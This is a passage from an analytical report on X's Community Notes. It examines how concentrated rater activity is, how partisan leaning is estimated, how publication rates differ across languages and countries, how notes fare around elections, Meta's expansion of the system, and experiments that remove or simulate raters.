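| Top 1% | 10,700 | 23.1% | 4,600 |
| Next 9% | 96,100 | 38.4% | 850 |
| Other 90% | 961,100 | 38.5% | 85 |

If the most active raters spread their ratings across notes the same way everyone else does, a note with 37 ratings, the median, has about 23 from the most active 10% of raters, including eight or nine from the most active 1%.

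Some inequality is unavoidable in totals that cover several years, because people who joined early have had longer to rate. But length of membership is not the main cause, because the coefficient is also high within single years. Nudo and colleagues calculated it as 0.69 for 2021, 0.78 for 2022, 0.81 for 2023 and 0.79 for both 2024 and 2025. Their conclusion describes a shrinking core of very active raters, but these yearly figures have hardly changed since 2022.

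Note writing is also concentrated. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes and found an inequality coefficient of 0.68 among writers. The top 10% of writers produced 58% of the notes, and the top 1% produced 28%. One account wrote 33,186 notes, about 2% of all notes in the first four years. Mohammadi and colleagues think it was probably automated, since it kept flagging cryptocurrency scams and linking to the same website. Inequality among writers active in the same month has fallen since late 2023, to a coefficient of about 0.5.

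Wikipedia and other volunteer projects also depend on a small core of people. This could matter here because the busiest raters' political leaning suggests that they may judge notes differently from everyone else.

### Estimating which side a rater favours

The public files identify the post that each note is about but not the account that posted it, so Nudo and colleagues used a set of notes that Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) assembled for *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. The set contains 218,382 notes on posts by 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic accounts. Renault and colleagues inferred each account's party in three ways, two using follower networks and one using a language model that classified recent posts. They kept only accounts for which at least two methods agreed. These notes received about 10% of all ratings, from 733,750 raters.

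According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, the set consists of English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that call a post misleading. Nudo and colleagues therefore count "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings as being against the post's author, and "not helpful" ratings as being for the author. For each person with at least 30 ratings, they calculate:

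leaning = [(against Democrats − for Democrats) + (for Republicans − against Republicans)] / all ratings

The score is +1 for a rater who always sides with Republican authors and against Democratic ones, and −1 for the reverse. The average score was −0.08, which is slightly Democratic. The standard deviation was 0.69 out of a possible 1, so many raters were far from the middle.

The researchers then sorted raters into ten equal groups by how active they were on these notes. The busiest tenth leaned Republican, and its scores fell into two clusters that were further apart than in the other groups the researchers report. They measured this separation by dividing the distance between the clusters' centres by the clusters' typical spread, and a value above 2 indicates two distinct groups. The separation was 4.17 in the busiest tenth and about 2.8 in each of the four least active tenths.

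Some of that increase probably comes from chance. Someone with 30 ratings who favours neither side will typically score about 0.18 above or below zero, which blurs the clusters among less active raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in their own estimates of rater factors. They warned that it comes partly from the model's penalties, which pull people with few ratings towards the middle. They still found two political camps among people with at least 50 ratings, and the split was clearer among those with at least 100.

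If the leaning scores are right, the pool leans slightly Democratic when each person counts once, but the people who supply the most ratings lean Republican. An AI trained on the ratings would learn disproportionately from these frequent raters.

### Whether an impartial rater can look partisan

The leaning score is based on the assumption that someone who treats both parties alike will end up near zero, which may be wrong because 60% of the notes in the set are on Republican posts, and notes about one side may be better founded than notes about the other. The invented raters below each rate 60 notes on Republican posts and 40 on Democratic ones. Only the last has a party preference.

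| Invented rater | Notes on Republican posts found helpful | Notes on Democratic posts found helpful | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | −0.20 |
| Approves of 70% on each side | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | −0.08 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | +0.20 |
| Sees better notes on Republican posts | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | −0.28 |
| Committed Republican | 6 of 60 | 36 of 40 | +0.80 |

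The second rater's score equals the pool average that Nudo and colleagues report. A pool of impartial people who found 70% of notes helpful would therefore look slightly Democratic, so the average is weak evidence of a real lean.

The fourth rater looks Democratic only because the notes on Republican posts were better. Renault and colleagues found evidence of such a difference. X published notes on 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, and writers and raters each contributed about half of this gap. Writers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be published (10.41% compared with 6.78%). The gap was largest for health, where 82% of published notes were on Republican posts. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts.

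A real difference in accuracy would make impartial raters look Democratic, so it can't explain why the busiest tenth of raters leans Republican. It may even hide part of that lean. Severity is a more plausible explanation. Someone who approved only the notes that X went on to publish would score about +0.13 without favouring either party. Nudo and colleagues don't report whether the busiest raters are more severe than others, so some of the shift may be unrelated to politics.

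For people who rate notes on both sides' posts in these proportions, severity alone can't move the score beyond 0.2 in either direction, so it can't explain the many scores far from zero. But some people may rate notes on only one side's posts. Someone who rates notes only on Republicans' posts, and finds nine in ten of them helpful, would score −0.8, even though we don't know how they would rate notes on Democrats' posts. The score thus combines what people choose to rate with how they judge it. Nudo and colleagues describe it as a proxy for partisan behaviour, not a measure of belief.

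Renault and colleagues treat approval of a note as evidence that the post was misleading, at least when the note passes the bridging test. Nudo and colleagues use the same notes but treat approval as evidence of the rater's politics. Both can be partly right, and separating the two explanations would require an independent judgement of each post.

Earlier research gives some reason to suspect partisanship. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) studied Birdwatch. According to a summary by Mohammadi and colleagues, it found that contributors were more likely to judge political opponents' posts negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Partisanship often predicted these judgements better than the content did. The judgements could still be correct, since people who look for errors mainly on the other side may find real ones.

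X has since made contributors anonymous, so raters can't look up a writer's politics, but they may still be able to guess them from the note. Andreou and Sirivianos compared 1.97 million notes with the rating histories of the people who wrote them, and 71.2% of the notes fell on the writer's own side of the main political scale, versus the 50% expected by chance. This may be partly because people write and rate on the same subjects.

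### What raters and writers pay attention to

Raters tend to return to the same accounts. Nudo and colleagues counted how many different authors' posts were involved as a person's ratings accumulated, and compared this with a version of the data in which they had shuffled the authors at random. They fitted the same curve to both:

different authors after r ratings = maximum × (1 − e^(−r / scale))

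For the real data, the maximum was about 428 authors and the scale about 633 ratings. For the shuffled data, the maximum was 970 authors and the scale 1,080 ratings. After 1,000 ratings, a typical person would therefore have rated notes on posts by about 340 different authors, compared with about 586 if authors came up at random.

Nudo and colleagues call this selectivity, but X's feed may cause much of it. People see many posts from accounts they follow and accounts X recommends to them, and the shuffled data don't reproduce these individual feeds. Either way, many of the same people may rate a prominent politician's posts again and again, and they may have firm opinions about the politician.

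The posts that writers choose to add notes to can be compared with the posts other users want noted, because X has let users with a verified phone number request a note on a post since July 2024. By May 2025, 1.69 million people had done so, more than had ever written or rated a note. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts that had each received at least five requests, the number at which X alerted its most successful writers.

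Writers had added notes to 53.6% of these posts. Chuai and colleagues' counts imply that the share was 47% for political posts and 58% for the others. After accounting for other features of the posts, the odds of receiving a note were 28.4% lower for political posts. Writers were more likely to add notes to posts that a language model judged more misleading.

The politics of the post's author mattered less. Chuai and colleagues scored authors from −1 to 1 according to whether they followed Democratic or Republican public figures. The odds of a note were about 11% higher at the Republican end than at the Democratic end. A stronger predictor was whether the author followed public figures whose statements fact-checkers had often found false. These scores were available for fewer than half of the authors.

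Writers may skip political posts because they don't see them, because opinions are hard to check, or because they expect notes on them to fail. Alerts seem to help with the first problem, since successful writers chose more political posts after X alerted them. But alerts usually came too late. The median post took 13.4 hours to reach five requests, while the median first note appeared after 8.2 hours. Only about 12% of requested posts had a note that an alert could have prompted.

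Mohammadi and colleagues found that politics was consistently the largest subject of English-language notes, at roughly 30–45% each month. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, none of which had been published when they wrote their paper. People who request notes want even more attention to politics than writers give it, but they are also volunteers, so their requests may not reflect what most users want.

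### Who stops writing

Writers have good reason to expect that political notes won't be published. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. If writers tend to leave when their notes go unpublished, those who write about contested subjects should be the most likely to leave, and the remaining writers would increasingly be people who prefer easier subjects.

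Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time writers and found no clear effect of having a first note published on whether they wrote another. They first estimated that publication raised the chance by about five percentage points, a figure that Mohammadi and colleagues repeat. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' revised estimate is 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to +23.5, so the effect could be large or absent.

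The estimate became less certain because the original comparison wrongly treated writers whose notes had a final score just below 0.40 as if their notes had never appeared. X lets a published note fall to 0.39 before removing it, and about 78% of notes with final scores between 0.39 and 0.40 had been public at some point. The revised analysis leaves out notes within 0.01 of the threshold and accounts for whether each note ever appeared.

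In May 2025, a fault briefly hid all notes on X, and the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people evidently kept contributing, although some may not have noticed that the notes had disappeared.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues didn't compare writers by subject or political leaning, so we don't know whether people who write about politics leave sooner. People who only rate have no notes of their own that could go unpublished, but they may still leave if the notes they support never appear.

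## How languages and countries compare

The partisan scores above come from English-language notes on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, so they don't measure contributors in Japan or Brazil. X began extending Community Notes beyond the United States in December 2022, starting with Canada, and has offered it everywhere since September 2024. The public files don't include a note's language or a contributor's country, so researchers have to infer both, mostly from the text of the notes.

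### Who writes in which language

In *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) ran language-detection software on all 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 and found 79 languages. English accounted for 62% of the notes, and the five most common languages together for 91%.

| Language | Writers | Notes | Published |
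|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 18,802 | 62,753 | 9.2% |
| Japanese | 11,494 | 58,776 | 11.6% |
| Portuguese | 9,382 | 42,140 | 13.0% |
| French | 9,237 | 34,576 | 11.2% |
| German | 4,440 | 14,891 | 7.1% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 16.5% |
| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 5.8% |
| Italian | 1,199 | 3,224 | 8.0% |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% |
| Serbian | 494 | 1,818 | 24.3% |

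Thirty-four languages had ten notes or fewer, and 15 of those had just one. These smallest counts are unreliable because the software assigned a language to every note, even when its confidence was low. When the researchers required 90% confidence, the software left 45% of the notes unclassified, and the number of languages with a single note fell to five. The ten languages with the most notes stayed almost the same.

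Launch dates explain some of the unevenness, since the languages with the most notes are mostly those of countries that joined early. But Italy and Germany joined in the same month and are about equally active on X, yet there are nearly five German notes for every Italian one. Hebrew notes outnumber Arabic ones by more than two to one, although Israel joined at the same time as several Arabic-speaking countries. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some communities may have fewer written sources to link to, or fewer people who can afford to do unpaid work. They add that bilingual users may prefer to write in their other language.

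India shows how much that last possibility matters. It is one of the ten countries that post most on X, yet the researchers found only 667 notes in seven of its languages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, sorted notes by country instead. They began with notes that were written in one of a country's national languages and cited one of its news outlets or websites. They then assigned each rater to the country whose notes that person rated most often, used those raters to place the remaining notes, and repeated the process. India came out among the ten countries with the most notes, so its contributors seem to write mostly in English, which only a minority of Indians speak.

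Figures for whole countries are scarcer. X's representative told Canada's parliament in 2024 that 30,000 of its 800,000 contributors (3.75%) were Canadian. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, but we can't tell whether Canadians are overrepresented without knowing their share of X's users. Canadians' share of contributors also partly reflects X's decisions, because X usually admits people from a separate waiting list for each country, according to DDIA.

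Within the European Union, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's estimated number of contributors and its number of active users. Large countries have more of both, so a country could have half as many contributors per user as its neighbours without lowering the correlation much.

### Spanish notes and the wait for ratings

Spanish is the second-largest language in Community Notes, and DDIA compared it with English using data up to March 2025. Over the whole period, X published 7.1% of English notes and 4.7% of Spanish ones. Of the Spanish notes written in 2024, 37% never received a rating, compared with 8% of English notes.

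Braga (2025), in *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation*, used this contrast to argue that Spanish speakers get worse service. But the gap had closed by early 2025, when the unrated share was 15% for Spanish and 17% for English. The Spanish publication rate also overtook the English rate between 2023 and early 2025, rising from 3.6% to 7.1% while the English rate fell from 9.5% to 4.9%.

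DDIA downloaded the data two days after the last note in it was written, so some of the newest notes had had little time to receive ratings. This probably made the early 2025 figures look worse in both languages. Stewart and colleagues waited at least two weeks before counting and also found a higher publication rate for Spanish than for English.

DDIA's counts of unrated notes also need careful reading. It reports 58,859 unrated notes in Spanish and gives their share as 15%, but that is about 36% of the 165,000 Spanish notes ever written. The count probably covers all years and the percentage only the latest months.

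Spanish became widely used in Community Notes only in 2023, when X admitted contributors from Spain and much of Latin America. The improvement since then suggests that a new pool can take a year or two to gain enough raters for the notes its writers produce.

### One language, several publication rates

Studies of the same language often report very different publication rates. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025), a comment from Germany's Institute for Democracy and Civil Society, puts the rate for German at 6%, about half the rate some other researchers found.

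| Source | German notes counted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Democracy and Civil Society | 35,508 notes | 6.3% |
| Stewart and colleagues | All notes, September 2024 to June 2025 | 7.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Notes calling a post misleading, around the February 2025 election | 11.9% |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | Notes with at least five ratings, to June 2026 | 12.1% |

The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different notes. Andreou and Sirivianos left out notes with fewer than five ratings, which X almost never publishes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left out the 27% of notes that argue a post needs no note, because X never displays those. Stewart and colleagues' figures imply that X published about 8.25% of all notes across all languages. Dividing that by the remaining 73% gives 11.3%, close to the 12.0% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report for all countries.

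Counting posts instead of notes raises the rate again, because a post may have several proposed notes and only one has to be published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 29.0% of posts with proposed notes in Turkey had one published, compared with 19.8% in France, 12.6% in Israel and 11.1% in Argentina.

The German institute also reports that 91% of German notes "do not receive enough votes". That overstates the shortage, because raters disagreed about some of these notes and others were never serious candidates. In a sample the institute examined, 55.5% of the notes were opinions, mischief or arguments about other notes rather than fact-checks. Of the 7,353 people who had written a German note, 3,175 had written only one, while 7% wrote half of all the notes.

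Reported delays vary for a similar reason. DDIA found an average of 14 days from submission to publication, a figure that several criticisms of the system cite, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes published in early 2025 succeeded within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being written. DDIA measured the time until a note was definitively published. Because X locks a note's status after two weeks, the 14 days probably reflect that lock rather than the wait before readers see the note.

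### Whether small languages lack ratings or lose under the rule

A low publication rate can mean that too few people rated a language's notes, or that the notes did worse than others with the same number of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos tried to distinguish between these explanations, starting with Greek. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% of all notes.

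They used standardisation, a method that demographers also use to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. They divided notes into six bands by number of ratings, from 5–9 to 500 or more, and calculated the Greek publication rate in each band. They then averaged these rates using the shares of all notes in each band:

standardised rate = sum of (share of all notes in band × Greek publication rate in band)

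Suppose that in every language X publishes 2% of notes with fewer than 20 ratings and 15% of the rest. If half of Greek notes and a third of all notes have fewer than 20 ratings, X publishes 8.5% of Greek notes and 10.7% of notes overall. This gap comes entirely from the difference in rating counts, so standardising Greek notes to the overall mix of rating counts raises their rate to 10.7%. The actual shares of notes with fewer than 20 ratings are 51.0% for Greek and 33.2% overall.

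With the real data, the Greek rate rises to 11.68% (95% interval: 9.96% to 13.50%). Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that most of the Greek shortfall comes from the number of ratings rather than how the rule treats the notes. They repeated the calculation for nine other groups, eight of which appear here with Greek.

| Group | Notes | Median ratings | Published | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
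| Portuguese | 411,056 | 33 | 13.26% | 13.74% |
| French | 295,419 | 34 | 13.96% | 14.35% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Turkish | 134,332 | 35 | 13.21% | 13.34% |
| German | 62,338 | 30 | 12.13% | 13.20% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |

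Only Hindi stays below the overall rate after standardisation. Portuguese, French and Turkish notes do better than average even before standardisation, so X's rule doesn't put non-English notes at a general disadvantage. The difference between languages with many raters and languages with few matters more than the difference between English and other languages.

The standardised figures may still be too favourable to small languages. In every band below 100 ratings, X published Greek notes less often than other notes. The high Greek average depends on 254 notes with 100 to 499 ratings. X published 30.71% of these (about 78 of the 149 published Greek notes), compared with 17.71% of all notes in that band.

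Publishing a note brings it more ratings, because many more people then see it. Suppose every Greek note gets 15 ratings, X publishes 8% of them, and each published note then gets 100 more. Every Greek note with over 100 ratings would then be a published one. About 24% of all notes have that many ratings, so standardising would turn a true rate of 8% into 24%. The real distortion goes in the same direction. It must be much smaller, though, since most Greek notes with 100 to 499 ratings remained unpublished. It may also explain part of the jump in the Korean figure. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge the problem and report both rates for that reason. Counting only the ratings each note had before publication would be a better test.

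The calculation also misses the worst shortages because it leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings, including the Spanish notes that nobody rated in 2024.

### How reliable the language groups are

Andreou and Sirivianos identified languages by their letters, so a note counts as Greek if it contains at least one Greek character. That works fairly well for Greek but badly for languages that share an alphabet. French and Portuguese notes often end up in each other's groups because both languages use ç and accented vowels. Spanish has no group of its own, and most Spanish notes are counted as Portuguese.

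The remaining group, Chinese, probably consists almost entirely of Japanese notes, because Japanese writing uses Chinese characters and the two groups have nearly the same size, median and publication rate. Stewart and colleagues, using better software, didn't find more than 1,000 Chinese notes. They also found higher publication rates for Portuguese, French and Turkish than for English, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the letter-matching method.

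A high publication rate doesn't always mean that opposing groups agree. X published 24.3% of Serbian notes, the highest rate among the larger languages, although only 494 people had written any. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the words in published notes near the middle of the main scale with those in published notes far from it. Serbian political terms, including the surname of President Aleksandar Vučić, were typical of the notes far from the middle. This may be because most Serbian contributors share a view of the government, so their notes pass with little opposition.

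X has separate models for newer regions and for non-English-speaking communities, which are meant to help more notes there get a verdict. These models don't seem to cover the smallest rater pools. None of the 149 published Greek notes got its status from a model for a particular group, and X hadn't assigned 1,885 of the 1,921 Greek notes to any such group.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that X's adjustments stop working when a language has fewer than about 100 notes. In their data, 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none published. Chance accounts for some of this. At the overall publication rate of about 8%, a language with ten notes would have none published 42% of the time, and a language with one note 92% of the time.

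### Hindi and other South Asian languages

*X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about the rule. The center found only 1,737 notes in South Asian languages among 1.85 million, or 0.094%, although the region has about a quarter of the world's population and 5% of X's monthly users. *How X’s Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation* (Bassett, 2025), an article by the center's research director, gives a slightly lower count of 1,608 and adds that only 37 of those notes (2.3%) became public.

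A later count is similar. Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), a submission from an Indian group, found 2,241 notes in ten languages up to December 2025, 55 of which had helpful status. Hindi had 40 published notes out of 1,264. Tamil, which has about 80 million native speakers, had 4 out of 224. An AI trained on such ratings would have almost no data on which Tamil notes readers find helpful.

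According to Bassett, South Asian notes are marked helpful about as often as English ones, but fewer than 40% pass the bridging test, compared with roughly 65% in other languages. It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all notes, because X publishes fewer than one in ten English notes. They could be shares of the notes that reached a verdict, since 65% of such English notes were rated helpful in Stewart and colleagues' data. But that wouldn't explain the 40%, because the Trusted Information Alliance's counts give 76% for Indian languages (55 of 72).

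The center also misdescribes the test's threshold of 0.40. That threshold applies to the note intercept, which already combines approval with viewpoint. The center treats it as the share of raters who must find a note helpful, and treats bridging as a separate second step.

This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The penalties in X's model mean that a note can fail the bridging test because it has too few ratings, even if ten people from both sides like it. Bassett herself names a shortage of raters as the main problem, and Andreou and Sirivianos would describe the same failure as a lack of supply.

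Hindi seems to have a further problem, because a shortage of ratings explains little of the gap for Hindi notes. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, these notes had a median of 31 ratings, not far below the overall median of 37, so standardisation raised their publication rate by less than one percentage point. The Hindi group is imperfect, since it includes any note with a Devanagari character, and Marathi and Nepali also use that script. It also excludes notes with fewer than five ratings, which helps explain why its publication rate is 8.39%, compared with 3.2% in the Trusted Information Alliance's figures.

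Subject matter could explain part of the remaining difference. The center found that note-writing in South Asian languages jumps 10- to 20-fold around elections, and notes about elections do badly everywhere. The largest surge came during India's general election of April to June 2024, but India had joined Community Notes only that April, so the feature's novelty may have caused part of the surge. Some notes were also plainly unsuitable, such as one in Hindi that called supporters of the opposition Congress party "Italian-mafia supporters".

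The Trusted Information Alliance, citing the center's study, adds that South Asian notes typically need more than 80 ratings to be published. If that number includes ratings that arrived after publication, it overstates how many the notes needed.

### One political scale for thirteen countries

X developed its model in the United States, where a single left-right scale describes most political conflict fairly well. Many other countries have several large parties that disagree along more than one such scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the model's single scale captures politics in those countries.

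Because contributors are anonymous, the researchers instead studied the people whose posts received notes. They estimated each poster's politics from the members of parliament that person followed, assuming that people tend to follow politicians they agree with. An expert survey of parties supplied two labelled scales, one from left to right and one for hostility to elites. The researchers then checked whether a poster's position on these scales predicted the sign of the note factor, which shows which side of X's scale the note fell on.

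In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. For each of the 13 countries, the researchers also found the single line that best explained whom people followed. If we pick one note at random from each side of X's scale, we can tell which note is which by comparing the two authors' positions on that line. This is right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranges from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

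X's scale therefore follows the main political divide in each country. In Japan and Brazil, it reflects attitudes to elites as well as left-right politics. This fits with the second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found, which a single number can only partly capture.

In a multiparty system, this affects which agreements count as bridging. Suppose a country's main conflict is between two established parties and an anti-elite party. The established parties disagree about taxes, but the model places their supporters on the same side because they usually rate notes alike. A note on taxes that only these supporters liked would get little credit for bridging, while one that the anti-elite party's supporters also liked would get much more.

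The study shows what the scale measures, but it doesn't show whether raters are politically typical of their countries. French raters could be much further left than French users and still divide along the same line.

### What happens around elections

Because the scale follows the main political divide, notes on the most divisive subjects should be the least likely to pass. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined four elections, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

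| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The rate for election notes was about half the general rate in the United States and about three quarters in the other three countries. The researchers identified election notes by keyword, and some keywords were broad. The British list included "economy", "tax" and "Scotland", so the British comparison is partly between political notes in general and all notes.

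Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation and regard it as a risk to elections. That follows only if many of the unpublished notes were accurate, and publication rates don't measure accuracy. Stewart and colleagues cite some evidence that many were. In a 2024 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation had not been published. X could publish more of these notes by lowering its threshold, but it would also publish more notes that only one side accepts.

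Politicians on both sides in Brazil benefit because few of their posts get a published note. Among posts with proposed notes that were still online, the share with a published note was 0.8% for President Lula and 0.9% for his rival Jair Bolsonaro, compared with 33.1% for one widely read conspiracy account in the United States. Deletions may account for part of the difference, since users had deleted 33.4% of posts with a published note but only 15.1% of the others. Deletions don't affect the election comparison, because it used the text of the notes, which remains available after a post is deleted.

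### Who judges notes about other countries

When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted notes by country, the United States accounted for more than half of them. Japan came second, ahead of Britain, Brazil and France. If American raters decided many of the notes about other countries, the people who know a subject best might have little say in those notes. The available studies measure this only in part.

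Foreign subjects aren't always harder to agree on. Among notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti assigned to the United States, X published 11.7% of those about Russia and Ukraine, compared with 6.0% of those about American politics and 5.5% of those about Israel and the Palestinians. Agreement seems to depend on how far a foreign conflict also divides Americans.

Nobody outside X can see where the raters of a particular note live. Nigeria, whose official language is English, is among the ten countries that post most on X. An English note about a Nigerian election could be published because of ratings from Nigerians, Americans or both. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's country labels can't show which, because they depend partly on who rated the note. If Americans rated most of the notes on a Nigerian politician, the method could label those notes American.

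The bridging rule doesn't require approval from more than one country either. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X's regional and language groups explain only 3.9% of the variation in active raters' positions on the main scale. People from different places are therefore spread along the whole scale, and Americans alone can give a note approval from both ends. None of these studies compares how local and foreign raters judged the same notes. X could make that comparison possible by publishing each rater's country, at least for countries with enough raters to protect their anonymity.

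### Meta's expansion

*The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) gives Meta's figures for September 2025, when all its raters were still American. Meta had about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, and had published 6% of the notes, or about 900. In 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which factors to consider when deciding which countries to leave out of an expansion. In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries.

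Several groups argued in the Board's consultation that notes shouldn't replace professional fact-checkers. The Trusted Information Alliance gave an example from November 2025, when a politician in Delhi posted photographs of two leaders visiting the same hospital patient. The patient wore a plaster in only one photograph, and the post hinted that the injury was staged. Fact-checkers explained that the visits had taken place on different days, but the post still had no note when the group wrote to the Board.

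Volunteers also rely somewhat on fact-checkers. In Stewart and colleagues' data, X published 12.7% of notes that linked to a certified fact-checking organisation and 8.1% of other notes. Only 3.2% of notes contained such a link, so losing these sources would affect few notes directly. But 24 languages have just one certified organisation that publishes mainly in that language, and many such organisations depend on money from Meta.

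Deciding how to help small pools is more difficult. The German institute wants Meta to adjust its thresholds, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate suggests that X temporarily lower its thresholds for underrepresented languages. In the earlier example, a note that both sides liked had a score of 0.32 after ten ratings, so it would be published if the threshold were 0.30. But a lower threshold would also make it easier for ten people working together to get their own note published. Andreou and Sirivianos oppose lower thresholds for this reason and recommend recruiting more raters in each language.

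The center, like Andreou and Sirivianos, also proposes machine translation, so that people who don't speak a language could rate notes written in it. This would produce more ratings but make the pool less representative of the people who read the notes. The same problem could arise in Latin America without translation. Most of the countries in Meta's test share Spanish, so Meta could combine their raters into one large pool and avoid the shortage that X's Spanish notes had in 2024. Mexicans could then outnumber Uruguayans among the raters of a note about Uruguay's elections.

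## What changes when the algorithm is run with different raters

X releases both its code and its ratings, so researchers can remove raters or add invented ones, rerun the algorithm, and see which notes still pass. These experiments test whether a different pool of raters would have produced different results, which researchers can't learn from counting raters by activity, politics or language.

### Removing the busiest raters

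Nudo and colleagues ran X's software on the real ratings, then ran it seven more times, each time leaving out the ratings of between 10 and 10,000 of the most active raters. They also switched off X's two-week lock so that every status could change.

With all raters included, 152,565 notes had helpful status. According to the paper's text, 4,587 of them (3%) lost it when the ten most active raters were removed. But the paper's heatmap gives the matching total, 147,978, for the removal of 100 raters, so the text may have the wrong number of raters. The 4,587 is also the difference between the two totals, so if some notes gained helpful status, more than 4,587 lost it.

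Without the 10,000 most active raters, the total was 137,535, a net fall of 9.9%. The researchers compared the old and new sets of published notes using the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = notes in both sets / notes in at least one set

The similarity between the two runs was 86.6% for notes rated helpful and 69% for notes rated not helpful. Given the total number of helpful notes in each run, the first figure implies that about 134,600 notes kept their helpful status, 17,900 (12%) lost it and 2,900 gained it.

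These 10,000 people are 0.77% of the 1.3 million raters. The paper gives the figure as about 0.007% because it prints fractions as if they were percentages. The correction makes the result less surprising. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings, so removing 10,000 people probably removed about a fifth of all ratings. A tenth fewer published notes is a fairly modest change after losing that much data, although Nudo and colleagues call the system "structurally unstable".

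Notes could have lost their status because the busiest raters held different views from everyone else, or because fewer ratings remained. Laprevotte's formula for the effect of X's penalties shows how a drop in the number of ratings can be enough by itself. A note with 37 ratings and an average leftover approval of 0.50 has an intercept of 0.50 × 37 / 45.97, or 0.402, which is just enough for publication. If the note loses eight ratings that were typical of the rest, its average approval stays at 0.50, but its intercept falls to 0.50 × 29 / 37.97, or 0.382, which is too low for publication.

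This effect is small for notes with hundreds of ratings, so it probably doesn't explain every loss. It also can't explain the 2,900 notes that gained the status, although removing ratings at random would help some notes by chance.

A fair comparison would remove the same number of ratings from each note at random. If about as many notes changed status, the busiest raters' views would matter little. Nudo and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their test shows that X relies on the busiest raters' work, but not that those raters' politics changes the notes' status. They also acknowledge that they held everyone else's behaviour fixed, though other contributors might have rated more if the busiest ones had been absent.

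### Simulated raters with known biases

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulates both the notes and the raters, so each note's true helpfulness is known. Nobody knows this for real notes, which is why removing real raters can't show whether the verdicts get better or worse. Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and a true bias, and each simulated rater has a true leniency and a true bias. These values, with some randomness, determine the ratings. X's software then scores the notes, and the researchers compare its decisions with those it would have made using the true values.

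The two main measures of error are the suppression rate, which is the share of helpful notes that the software doesn't publish, and the pollution rate, which is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. When 2,000 raters without opposing camps each rated all of 2,000 notes, the suppression rate was only 1.3% and the pollution rate 7.0%.

Real raters see only a small fraction of all notes, so the main simulations used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X. The suppression rate was now above 40% in every condition, and it passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The pollution rate reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised.

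Polarised raters lowered the pollution rate, perhaps because the software can detect one-sided approval more easily when the sides are far apart. But both error rates rose when raters preferred to rate notes that shared their bias, and fell when they preferred to rate notes from the other side. The error rates therefore depend on which notes people choose to rate as well as on what they believe. Someone who mainly rates notes criticising the other party's posts may add to the errors even if each rating is honest.

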